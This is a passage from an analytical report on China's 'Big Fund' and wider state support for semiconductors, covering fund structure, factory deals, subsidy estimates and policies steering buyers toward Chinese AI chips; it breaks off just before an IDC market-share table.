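The shareholdings come mainly from SMIC's *关于订立中芯南方新合资合同及新增资扩股协议暨关联交易的公告* (2025), a notice about one of its factories. SMIC describes the purpose of all three phases there in almost the same words: to invest across the chip industry, mainly in production, design, packaging, equipment and materials. The priorities in the table are therefore based on what each phase has bought and what analysts expect. Among brokers, GF Securities put manufacturing's share of Phase I at 60% or more, and CSC Financial put its share of Phase II at 75%.

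The Finance Ministry pledged 36 billion yuan to Phase I, about 22 billion to Phase II and 60 billion to Phase III, though its share of the fund has fallen since 2014. Phase II brought in more local governments, which often want the factories built in their own cities. China Tobacco, the state cigarette monopoly, invested in the first two phases, probably because it has a lot of cash and the government can tell it where to invest.

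The large state banks joined in Phase III. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China and China Construction Bank each pledged 21.5 billion yuan. Bank of Communications pledged 20 billion and Postal Savings Bank 8 billion, for a total of 114 billion. TechNode lists the first five among the largest shareholders. Banks usually lend to chipmakers, which gives them an early claim on the money if a project fails. As shareholders of the fund, they take more risk in exchange for a share of any profit.

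Phase III has not received all of this money yet. China Construction Bank has up to ten years from the fund's registration to pay its part, according to Caixin Global. If every shareholder paid evenly over ten years, the fund would get about 34 billion yuan, or $4.8 billion, a year. Pan's *Tech war* compares Phase III's $47.5 billion with the $53 billion in incentives under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Much of the American money is grants that companies can keep, while the Chinese fund expects to sell its stakes.

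Phase III invests directly and through three smaller funds, and supplies nearly all of their capital:

| Fund beneath Phase III | Pledged capital | Manager | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huaxin Dingxin | About 93 billion yuan | Sino IC Capital | Hua Hong's third factory in Wuxi |
| Guotou Jixin | About 71 billion yuan | An arm of the State Development and Investment Corporation | A supplier of parts for chipmaking tools |
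| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan | Guozhi Investment, based in Shanghai | AI companies, including the model developer DeepSeek |

SMIC describes Phase III itself as "self-managed", so Sino IC Capital no longer manages all of the fund's money. The corruption cases may be the reason. The AI fund also extends the Big Fund's investments beyond chips to the companies that use them.

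Together these three funds account for about 224 billion yuan, or 65% of Phase III's registered capital. Phase III also promised SMIC about 13 billion yuan directly in December 2025. That leaves roughly 107 billion yuan without a publicly known destination. Companies have received much less than the amount pledged, because the smaller funds still have to invest the money. Huaxin Dingxin's contribution to the Wuxi factory, for example, is a little over 4 billion yuan, less than 5% of the fund's capital. The Big Fund has no website and discloses little, so most information about its spending comes from company filings and registration records. There seems to be no public total for the amount paid in or invested.

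Registered capital can also understate an investment. Investors who join a company after its value has risen pay more than face value for their shares, and the company records the excess separately from registered capital. Shenyang Zhengxin, a parts company, raised 2.17 billion yuan in 2025 to buy a supplier, but its registered capital is about 11 million yuan. Registered capital is usually a better guide to the size of a fund, because a fund's first shareholders pay face value.

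### What the fund has backed

The fund has invested at almost every step of chip production, though it has since sold some of its stakes.

| Step | Companies the fund has backed | Connection to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Empyrean | Covers only part of the design work |
| Chip design | UNISOC, GigaDevice | Small; they mainly make chips for other uses |
| Logic factories | SMIC, Hua Hong | SMIC makes processors for Huawei |
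| Memory factories | YMTC, Changxin Xinqiao | Storage, and memory technology needed for HBM |
| Tools | AMEC, Piotech, Changchuan | Etching, deposition and testing |
| Parts and materials | Shenyang Zhengxin, National Silicon Industry Group | Gas-flow parts for tools, and silicon wafers |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu | Possible suppliers for large AI packages |

SMIC is probably the most important of these. The fund owns part of SMIC itself and of several subsidiaries that run its factories. Until 2026, Phase I also owned 32% of SMIC North, which can process more than 70,000 wafers a month at 65 to 24 nm. SMIC already owned 51%, and it offered the other owners new SMIC shares in exchange for their stakes.

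The deal valued SMIC North at 82.9 billion yuan, about twice its net assets, according to SMIC's *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction* (2025). Phase I got 357 million SMIC shares worth 26.5 billion yuan, and its stake in SMIC was set to rise from 4.79% to 8.66%. SMIC completed the deal in June 2026. It was the largest takeover ever on the Star Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, according to Cao's *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout* (2026).

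However, Phase I was already third on SMIC's list of shareholders before the deal. HKSCC Nominees, which holds shares for many investors in Hong Kong, is first. A subsidiary of the state telecoms group Datang is second, with about 13% after the deal. Phase I is therefore probably SMIC's second-largest owner in practice. Phase II has another 1.5%, so the two phases together own about 10% of SMIC.

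The deal paid the fund no cash, but it also made the fund's investment easier to sell later. The stake in SMIC North was hard to sell because other investors rarely want a minority share in a subsidiary. SMIC shares trade every day, although Phase I agreed not to sell the new ones for 12 months. Hua Hong has proposed a similar exchange for a Shanghai foundry partly owned by Phase II.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, makes chips on older and speciality processes. Its products include power devices, which control electric current, and small memories built into other chips. In 2023 the Big Fund agreed to put $1.165 billion into Hua Hong's second factory in Wuxi, which was to cost $6.7 billion and make chips at 65, 55 and 40 nm, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab*.

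A third factory in the same city is to process about 55,000 wafers a month. Huaxin Dingxin agreed in September 2026 to pay $625.5 million for 15% of it. The new shareholders were in the business register by early October, according to 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026). So Phase III, which many analysts associate with AI and supply-chain bottlenecks, still pays for older processes.

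In 2023 the fund made two large investments in memory. It put about 13 billion yuan into YMTC, then 14.56 billion into Changxin Xinqiao, a CXMT affiliate, for 33.15% of its registered capital, which implies a total of about 44 billion yuan. CXMT's HBM builds on its ordinary memory. But the fund invested in Xinqiao before CXMT moved into HBM3E, and most of the memory that CXMT and its affiliates make goes into phones, computers and servers.

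Among chipmaking tool companies, the fund has mostly backed those in etching and deposition, such as AMEC and Piotech. China was already making progress in both fields. None of the companies in the table makes lithography scanners, which the state supports in other ways, including through Aishengna.

The fund has more recently begun investing in parts for chipmaking tools. In July 2026 Guotou Jixin became a shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, according to 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026). A year earlier, a subsidiary of Shenyang Zhengxin had bought control of Compart, a Singapore-based supplier of parts that control gas flow in those tools. The subsidiary used 2.17 billion yuan from investors and a bank loan of 1 billion yuan. Compart has more than 70% of the world market for one type of gas-flow block and sells to the leading foreign toolmakers. The purchase gives Chinese investors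 a supplier that would have been hard to copy, though foreign rules may still apply to its main factories and customers.

### How one factory deal works

The clearest link between the fund and AI chips is SMIC South, a Shanghai subsidiary that makes SMIC's chips at 14 nm and below. It runs SMIC's 7 nm process, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). On 29 December 2025, SMIC and four state investors agreed to put another $7.78 billion into SMIC South.

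| Investor | New money | For each dollar from Phase III | Share of SMIC South afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | $3.66 billion | $2.00 | 41.6% |
| Big Fund Phase III | $1.83 billion | $1.00 | 8.4% |
| Three Shanghai state investors | $2.28 billion | $1.25 | 17.9% |
| Big Fund Phases I and II | None | None | 24.3% |
| An older Shanghai state fund | None | None | 7.9% |

Others therefore contributed $3.25 for every dollar from Phase III. SMIC's notice lists the six state banks only as shareholders of Phase III, so their money is already included in the fund's $1.83 billion. TrendForce also counts them as investors in the deal.

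The new investors paid $2.17 for each dollar of registered capital. That price valued SMIC South at about $14 billion before the deal and $22 billion after it. The company's net assets were 57.5 billion yuan, or roughly $8 billion, in September 2025, so the investors paid about 1.7 times book value. SMIC South made a profit of 3.9 billion yuan in 2024, which helps to explain the higher price. Phase II had paid about one dollar per dollar of registered capital in 2020, so the fund's older phases made a large gain on paper. But state investors were on both sides of the negotiation, so the price is weaker evidence of SMIC South's value than a price paid by private investors would be.

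The investors owed 40% of their investment by the end of 2025, two days after signing, and the other 60% by the end of 2026. Phase III owed $733 million by the first deadline and $1.1 billion by the second. SMIC could use both its own money and outside financing for its part.

State investors own 58% of SMIC South after the deal, including 33% through the three phases of the Big Fund. SMIC still controls the company because it nominates four of the seven directors and runs daily operations. Phase I, Phase II and one of the Shanghai funds each nominate one director. Phase III can nominate only a member of the supervisory board, which monitors the directors. If an owner wants to sell to an outsider, the others can usually buy the stake first on the same terms.

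It is unclear how much of the money will pay for new machines. TrendForce expects SMIC South to use it mainly to develop technology and expand production. SMIC says the money is meant to reduce the company's debts relative to its assets. Both can happen, because a company with less debt can borrow more for its next expansion. But more capital does not remove the export controls on machines.

The ratio of other capital to fund capital varies by factory. SMM's *SMIC Holdings, National Integrated Circuit Fund II and Yizhuang State Investment* (2020) and *SMIC Joins Hands with State-Owned Companies to Expand Production Capacity* (2021) give the figures for SMIC's Beijing and Lingang ventures.

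| Factory company | Deal | Process | Fund's contribution | Other share capital per fund dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's newer Beijing venture | 2020 | 28 nm and older | $1.22 billion | $3.08 |
| SMIC's Lingang venture, Shanghai | 2021 | 28 nm and older | $0.92 billion | $4.96 |
| SMIC South | 2025 | 14 nm and below | $1.83 billion | $3.25 |
| Hua Hong's third Wuxi factory | 2026 | Speciality | $0.63 billion | $5.67 |

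Loans can raise the ratio further. The Lingang factory was to cost $8.87 billion, according to Evertiq's *SMIC adds USD 8.9 billion investment in Shanghai*, but its registered capital was $5.5 billion. If loans and other sources covered the difference, the project had $8.60 of other money for each dollar from the fund.

These ratios do not show that the fund attracted the other money. Much of that money also comes from the state, through city investment companies or development banks, and some may come indirectly from the Big Fund itself. Phase I, for instance, owns part of the older Shanghai fund that invested in SMIC South. Some of the other investors might have paid for the factories even without the Big Fund.

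SMIC needs outside capital, though. In 2025 its operations brought in 20 billion yuan in cash, while its investments used 42 billion. Shareholders, lenders and its own reserves had to cover the gap. Without the fund's money, SMIC would have had to build more slowly, borrow more or find other investors.

### How much of the money helps AI chips

In the foundry deals described here, the fund has spent about as much on older processes as on advanced ones. On the advanced side, its three phases account for about $4.3 billion of investment in SMIC South, counting the first two phases at face value. For older processes, they committed $3.9 billion to the newer Beijing venture, Lingang, and Hua Hong's second and third Wuxi factories. That figure excludes the original cost of Phase I's stake in SMIC North. With that included, older processes probably received more than half of the foundry money.

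Even the $4.3 billion did not all go to AI. SMIC South also makes Huawei's phone processors, which compete with AI chips for the same production lines. Huawei belongs to its employees and is not in the fund's portfolio. The fund helps it mainly by financing its suppliers.

Older factories can still help AI chips a little, though only indirectly. Interposers do not need the latest process, and data centres use many power chips of the kind that Hua Hong makes. Profits from older lines can also support newer ones. TrendForce reports that full ownership of SMIC North gives SMIC more cash to offset the cost of new factories.

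The fund's mix of investments makes more sense as a response to the goals of 2014 than as an AI strategy. A factory for 40 nm chips reduces imports, and AI became a priority only after Phases I and II had chosen many of their investments. Phase III's investments in SMIC South, tool parts and AI companies fit the new priority better, but its investment in Wuxi shows that the older goals remain. Phase III's largest contribution to AI chips so far is probably the $1.83 billion for SMIC South, about 4% of Phase III's registered capital.

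## How much does the state spend beyond the fund?

No reliable total exists. The figure most often quoted for chips alone is $142 billion for 2014–2023 (Tom's Hardware, *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*), almost three times the combined size of the Big Fund's first two phases. Such totals usually combine grants with investments that the state hopes to recover, and they leave out support that never appears in a budget, such as cheap loans and land.

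### The other channels

| Channel | Who provides the money | How it lowers a chipmaker's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial and city funds | Local governments and their companies | Share capital, which needs no interest or fixed repayment |
| Tax breaks | Mostly the central government | Less tax on profits, research and imported equipment |
| Bank loans | State banks | Lower interest, and credit that private lenders might refuse |
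| Land and power | Local governments and state utilities | Cheaper sites and lower running costs |
| Research programmes | Central and local governments | Grants for developing tools, materials and processes |
| Stock listings | Buyers of shares | Faster access to capital |
| "Patient capital" funds | State insurers and other companies | Share capital from investors who can wait |

Local governments can invest more in a single chipmaking project than the Big Fund does. In the 2025 deal for SMIC South, three Shanghai state investors together put in a quarter more than the Big Fund's Phase III did. Across all industries, China had set up more than 1,800 government guidance funds by 2021, according to the OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024). Many of these funds target the same industries, and economists at the International Monetary Fund warn in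 NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy* that local governments duplicate each other's efforts.

Tax breaks are most valuable to profitable companies. Under the policy package of August 2020, a chipmaker producing at 28 nm or below pays no corporate income tax for ten years, generally counted from its first profitable year. At 65 nm or below, it pays nothing for five years and half the normal 25% rate for another five. If SMIC South paid no tax on its 2024 profit of 3.9 billion yuan, it saved almost 1 billion yuan compared with the normal rate, or about 600 million compared with China's general 15% rate for high-tech companies. Until the end of 2027, chip companies can also deduct 220 yuan from their taxable profit for every 100 yuan they spend on research.

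State banks help by charging little for risk. From 2010 to 2022, the six largest lent to companies at an average of only 0.2 percentage points above the central bank's benchmark rate, according to OECD calculations from their annual reports. Large banks in other countries charged much more above their own base rates. Chinese banks also lend for political reasons. In 2016, China Development Bank promised the industry ministry at least 300 billion yuan of financing for *Made in China 2025*.

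Cheap land and power are harder to see in a company's accounts. Cheap electricity lowers production costs and raises gross profit, so a subsidised factory can look like an efficient one. Research grants are more visible, and the best known come from the 02 Special Project, a national programme that has supported chipmaking tools and processes since 2008. It has also supported lithography, where the Big Fund has invested little.

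A stock listing brings in mostly private money, but the state decides who may list. Shanghai's Star Market accepts companies that have never made a profit, and regulators favour chipmakers and other "hard technology" firms there. CXMT's offering of 29.5 billion yuan is about twice what the Big Fund put into Changxin Xinqiao, a CXMT affiliate. Such offerings are not state spending, because the buyers choose to invest and expect a return.

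In 2026 the government campaigned for more "patient capital", meaning money that can wait many years for a return. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July the Communist Party journal Qiushi ran three commentaries on the subject by the chairman of a state investment company. That same week China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan fund for chip companies. The insurer is putting in 4.999 billion yuan itself, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026), so the fund has brought in almost no outside money. Life insurers suit this role because many of their payments fall due decades later. If the investments fail, the insurer bears the loss, which does not appear in the government's budget.

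### Why headline sums mislead

China's government guidance funds raise less than they announce. By early 2020, funds across all industries had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion.

The same yuan can also appear in several totals. For example, Finance Ministry money can reach SMIC South through Phase I and then a Shanghai chip fund. Adding the ministry's contribution, the size of both funds and SMIC South's capital could count that money four times.

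A fund registered in October 2026 has pledges of 2.51 billion yuan, according to Eastmoney's *三家科创板上市半导体公司+沪昆两地国资 组建25亿元私募股权投资基金* (2026). A Shanghai state chip fund pledged 502.5 million and an investor owned by a development zone in Kunshan pledged 180 million, which together make up 27% of the total. Three listed chip companies, including the equipment maker AMEC, pledged 1.2 billion. A list of state-backed funds might include all 2.51 billion as new support, even though nearly half comes from the chip industry and the Shanghai fund's share may already be on the list.

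A CXMT subsidiary holds 30% of a 3.91-billion-yuan fund for advanced technology, alongside Alibaba, AMEC and a Shanghai state fund, according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026). CXMT and its affiliates have themselves received state capital, so some of the money in this fund may be state money being reinvested.

### Turning a loan or a stake into a subsidy

Loans and shares are only partly subsidies, because the state expects to get money back. For a loan, the subsidy is the interest that the company avoids:

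yearly subsidy = loan × (private interest rate − rate charged).

If a state bank lends a factory 10 billion yuan for seven years at 3.2%, and a private bank would have charged 4.5%, the factory saves 130 million yuan a year in interest. Future savings are worth less than money today, so economists discount them, here by 4.5% a year. At that rate, the seven years of savings are worth about 770 million yuan today, or 8% of the loan.

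For shares, the subsidy is the amount that a private investor would have refused to pay:

subsidy = amount invested − expected final value ÷ (1 + private return)^years.

Suppose a state fund pays 10 billion yuan for a stake that it expects to grow by 5% a year. After ten years, the stake would be worth 16.3 billion. A private investor who wanted 10% a year would pay only 6.3 billion for it today, so the subsidy is 3.7 billion. The table shows how the subsidy changes with the assumptions.

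| Support worth 10 billion yuan on paper | Private terms | State terms | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for seven years | 4.5% interest | 3.2% interest | 0.8 billion |
| Loan to a riskier company | 6% interest | 3.2% interest | 1.6 billion |
| Shares held for ten years | 10% return | 10% return | None |
| Shares held for ten years | 10% return | 5% return | 3.7 billion |
| Shares held for ten years | 10% return | No return | 6.1 billion |
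| Grant | None | None | 10 billion |

The two lower returns correspond to the Big Fund's reported targets. The fund officially aimed for 5% a year, but industry sources told the economist Barry Naughton that it also had a "strategic" part with a target of zero, according to the OECD.

Phase I seems to have done better than either. At the end of 2024 its net assets were twice what its shareholders had pledged ten years earlier, a growth rate of about 7% a year. If private investors would have wanted 10%, the subsidy was about 22 billion yuan, far less than the size of the fund. The estimate is rough, because the fund received its money gradually, which probably makes its true return higher, and because much of the gain exists only on paper. The period measured also matters. The OECD found below-market returns at the large chipmakers that the fund and its local counterparts had backed between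 2014 and 2019, before chip shares rose. The size of a subsidy depends on the return investors could reasonably expect when they invested, and there is no record of that expectation.

### What the main estimates count

The OECD uses company accounts to measure state support because governments disclose too little about their spending. This method includes support from cities and state banks as well as the central government. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* found that 21 large chip companies from around the world received more than $50 billion of support in 2014–2018. Support through cheap loans and shares was concentrated in China.

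Four of the 21 companies were Chinese. The OECD estimated the value of their cheap loans at $3.14 billion for Tsinghua Unigroup, $695 million for SMIC, $688 million for the packaging company JCET and $71 million for Hua Hong, according to TechNode (2019). Unigroup received about two thirds of the total. Its default on its bonds in 2020 suggests that its lenders had charged too little for the risk. Samsung and Intel received about as much state support as some of the Chinese companies, but much less relative to their sales.

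The OECD's method misses companies that publish no accounts. ChinaTalk's *China's SME Industrial Policy* instead compiles state investments, grants and tax credits for makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). It argues that the OECD's method is more accurate but captures only a small part of Chinese support. The 21 companies the OECD covers include no specialist equipment maker, and neither Huawei nor CXMT.

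The OECD's database of industrial subsidies, updated in June 2026, has more recent figures. It covers grants, tax breaks and cheap loans to the largest companies in 15 industries. Chip companies worldwide received subsidies worth just over 2% of their revenue on average between 2005 and 2024. For those based in China, subsidies reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022. Large Chinese companies across all 15 industries averaged 3.1% in 2024, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 24/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland.

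SMIC had sales of about $7.3 billion in 2022, so at the average Chinese rate of about 10% of sales, it would have received about $700 million that year, roughly a ninth of what it spent on factories and equipment. The true rate for Chinese chipmakers is probably higher, because the OECD does not yet count cheap share capital, which matters more in chips than cheap loans do. Other support is also getting harder to track, because many Chinese companies that used to list their grants one by one now publish only the total.

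The Chinese government rejected the OECD's findings as one-sided, the South China Morning Post reported. Two Chinese economists, Zhu and Guo, replied in more detail in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They studied more than 5,300 listed companies and found that emerging industries receive a minority of government subsidies and do not depend heavily on debt. This is a fair objection to the idea that cheap credit explains China's success in every new industry. But it is weak evidence about chips, because a small industry's share of all subsidies can be small and still be large relative to its sales.

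*Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), estimates what favoured industries across the whole economy gain from grants, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land, based on listed companies' financial reports and China's land registry. The total was 4.4% of GDP in 2023, including cash subsidies of 2.0% of GDP, according to passages quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China’s Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. That is about 5.6 trillion yuan a year. Phase III might receive roughly 34 billion yuan a year, or 0.6% of that amount.

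*Industrial Policy in a Strategically Contested Global Economy* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, about 1.73% of GDP for 2019. The two figures are too far apart for either to be a safe basis for estimating chip support, even if the chip industry's share were known.

### How other countries compare

The $142 billion comes from a chart by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used it in a March 2026 report. The SIA lobbies for American subsidies, so it has an interest in showing that rivals spend more. The table compares each total with the size of the economy.

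| | Support for chips, 2014–2023 | As a share of one year's GDP (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| China | $142 billion | 0.8% |
| South Korea | $55 billion | 3% |
| European Union | $47 billion | 0.3% |
| United States | $39 billion | 0.1% |
| Japan | $17.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Taiwan | $16 billion | 2% |

China spent the most, but South Korea and Taiwan spent more relative to their economies. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used a database of government policies and similarly found that China's support is not exceptional once they allow for the size of its market. The database leaves out Chinese provinces and cities, as NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* explains, so they had to fill the gap from other sources.

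China's support looks very large relative to the sales of its own chip companies. Chinese companies account for 4.5% of world chip sales and American ones for more than 50%, according to the SIA. On these figures, China spent roughly 40 times as much as the United States per dollar of sales. Comparing support with GDP is better for judging the burden on taxpayers, while comparing it with sales is better for judging how much help a company has against its competitors. But any country building an industry from a small base will have a high ratio of subsidies to sales.

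The figures for other countries are no more reliable than China's. The American $39 billion equals the budget for factory grants in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the government had not paid out most of that money by 2023. The European $47 billion is close to the €43 billion that the EU hoped to raise under its chips law, partly from private investors. According to the OECD, most support in Japan, South Korea and the United States comes as tax breaks, while European companies get more in grants.

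The full American programme is much larger than $39 billion. The Lowy Institute's *Chips, subsidies, security, and great power competition* puts it at $76 billion, including an early estimate for a 25% tax credit on new chip factories and equipment. Congress has since raised the credit to 35%. The credit has no cap, so its cost depends on how much companies build. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by Boston Consulting Group and the SIA, projects $2.3 trillion of private investment in chip factories worldwide in 2024–2032, with 30% in the United States. If half of the US share qualified for a 25% credit, the credit alone would cost about $86 billion.

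A like-for-like comparison would convert all support into its equivalent in grants. If half of China's $142 billion was share capital with a 5% expected return, as in the earlier example, and the rest was grants, the subsidy would be about $97 billion. That is 2.5 times the American factory grants, but only 1.3 times the $76 billion that includes the tax credit. However, the American programme runs well past 2023, and the Chinese figure leaves out Phase III. The two systems also became more alike in August 2025, when the US government took about 10% of Intel in return for grants it had already promised.

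TSMC spent roughly $180 billion on factories and equipment in 2014–2023, more than the estimated total of all Chinese state support. SMIC spent roughly $35 billion, some of which came from the state. The gap remained in 2025, when TSMC spent about $41 billion and SMIC about $8 billion. TSMC can pay for most of this from its profits, whereas SMIC needs outside capital.

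## How does the state create buyers for Chinese chips?

A chip factory needs customers as well as capital, but the first customers for a new AI chip are usually at a disadvantage. The software is immature, and some faults appear only after thousands of the chips have worked together for weeks. Customers report the faults, engineers fix them, and the foundry learns from each batch of wafers how to raise its yield. Later customers benefit from these improvements without having dealt with the early problems. Each company would therefore rather let others buy first, but if every company waits, the chip hardly improves.

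Higher sales also lower the average cost of each chip. If a chip and its software cost $1 billion to develop and each chip costs $5,000 to make, the designer must charge $25,000 per chip to break even on 50,000 chips, but only $7,000 on 500,000. Huawei received about $9,200 per AI chip in 2025, judging by its reported revenue and shipments. At that price, the designer in this example would have to sell about 240,000 chips to break even.

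For decades, Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with little success because foreign chips were generally better, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Allied export controls gave companies that might lose their foreign suppliers a reason to try Chinese chips early, even if those chips are worse.

Since 2025 the government has added pressure of its own, mostly through instructions that it has never published.

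| Measure | Date | Published text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure not to buy Nvidia's H20 | From July 2025 | A public summons to Nvidia, but no ban | Overtaken by the dispute over the H200 |
| Ban on Nvidia purchases by the largest technology companies | September 2025 | None | Relaxed for small batches of the H200 |
| Only Chinese AI chips in state-funded data centres | Autumn 2025 | None | Apparently still in force |
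| Cheaper power for data centres with Chinese chips | 2025 | No national rule | Unclear; varies by province |
| At least half of the tools in new chip factories from Chinese makers | 2025 | None | In use, with exceptions |
| Case-by-case import permission for the H200 | 2026 | None | No large-scale imports |
| National computing network | April 2026 | Yes, but not for the reported 80% Chinese share | Under construction |

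Unpublished guidance lets officials reverse course without announcing it or make exceptions when Chinese chips run short, and it gives trading partners no text to challenge. But it leaves companies unsure what they may buy, and outsiders have to rely on anonymous sources to learn what the rules are and how strictly officials apply them.

### Turning companies away from Nvidia

In July 2025, when the Trump administration promised to allow sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20. In September regulators banned the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). The ban included the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had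 designed to comply with American rules.

After Washington agreed in January 2026 to license exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. No shipment could satisfy both requirements, and for months none got through, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

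Beijing then let in a small number of Nvidia's H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer, although the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to protect demand for Chinese chips, and told them they could ship to Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping there could in principle satisfy both governments. But Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

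By mid-November Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* puts the stock waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000 chips, but names no source. It also cites a mainland price quote for an eight-chip H200 server that was roughly three times the price a year earlier. In October a Chinese university chose a supplier for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000. One quote and one small order are limited evidence, but they suggest that some Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips and would buy more if they could.

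### State-funded data centres and the national network

The government has most control over data centres that it helps to pay for. In autumn 2025 it told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, two sources told Reuters (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, published in Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along, according to China Economic Review's article of the same title.

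The guidance could reach far beyond government computers. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, according to investingLive (2025). The guidance's use of the word "any" would cover even a private project with a small local grant. But a technology company that pays for its own data centre can avoid this rule, which may be why regulators also put pressure on the largest companies directly.

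Some provinces have also subsidised electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut large centres' power bills by up to half. The saving is modest compared with the price of a chip. Suppose a chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock. At 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the price of green power in Inner Mongolia according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), its electricity costs about 4,600 yuan a year. Halving that would save 2,300 yuan (about $340) a year, or $1,700 over five years, which is about 18% of what Huawei earned per chip in 2025. The discount can offset the higher power use of Chinese chips, but it is probably too small to persuade a company that strongly prefers Nvidia.

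The national computing network could create much more demand. It is meant to link data centres across the country so that companies in the crowded east can use computing power from regions with cheap electricity. The leadership approved it in April 2026 as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water and power.

China's planning agency has drafted a budget of about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years for a network of AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). Under the draft, the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of its core technology, including AI chips. Nine days after Constantin's article, the agency's spokesperson said that market forces would play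 "a decisive role", according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The agency has not published the 80% share, and the final plan may differ from the draft.

If the government does spend $295 billion over five years, it will spend an average of $59 billion a year. The draft's split between chips, buildings and power equipment is not known. If AI chips took 40% of the money and Chinese companies supplied 80% of them, the network would buy about $19 billion of Chinese AI chips a year. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (Mujtaba, 2026). The network alone could therefore spend almost as much on Chinese AI chips each year as the whole market is expected to spend in 2026, though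 some of these purchases would replace ones the telecoms companies had already planned.

### Buyers for Chinese chipmaking tools

Toolmakers have the same problem as chip designers. A foundry that tries an unproven etching machine risks ruining wafers, so it prefers one that already works at TSMC. In 2025 officials began telling chipmakers that at least half of the equipment in new production lines must be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). This rule is also unpublished, but officials can enforce it because chipmakers need state approval to build or expand a factory. Applicants must show through their procurement tenders that they meet the threshold, three people told Reuters in the fuller text carried by GDN Online. Officials usually reject applications below 50%, according to Infrastructure Brief.

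The 50% target is hard to meet while most lithography scanners are foreign. If lithography takes a quarter of a factory's equipment budget and all of it goes abroad, Chinese companies must supply two thirds of everything else, far more than the roughly 40% they won in etching and deposition in 2025. A factory for older chips might reach the target with Chinese cleaning, etching and deposition tools. An advanced one probably could not, and officials grant waivers for advanced factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*. The rule therefore puts the least pressure on the factories that make AI chips. It could help those factories later if toolmakers improve their machines on older lines and then sell better versions to SMIC's advanced ones.

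### Who sells AI chips in China now

Huawei has gained the most. Its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and it expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware. The 2026 figure would be 57% of Morgan Stanley's estimate for all Chinese suppliers. Mujtaba seems to have misread the Financial Times in giving Huawei 60% of the entire Chinese market, since the newspaper wrote that Huawei's sales would grow by at least 60%.

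The most detailed market shares come from the research firm IDC, which counts the AI processors that each company ships. The table shows IDC's figures for 2025, from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), and for the first half of 2026, from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

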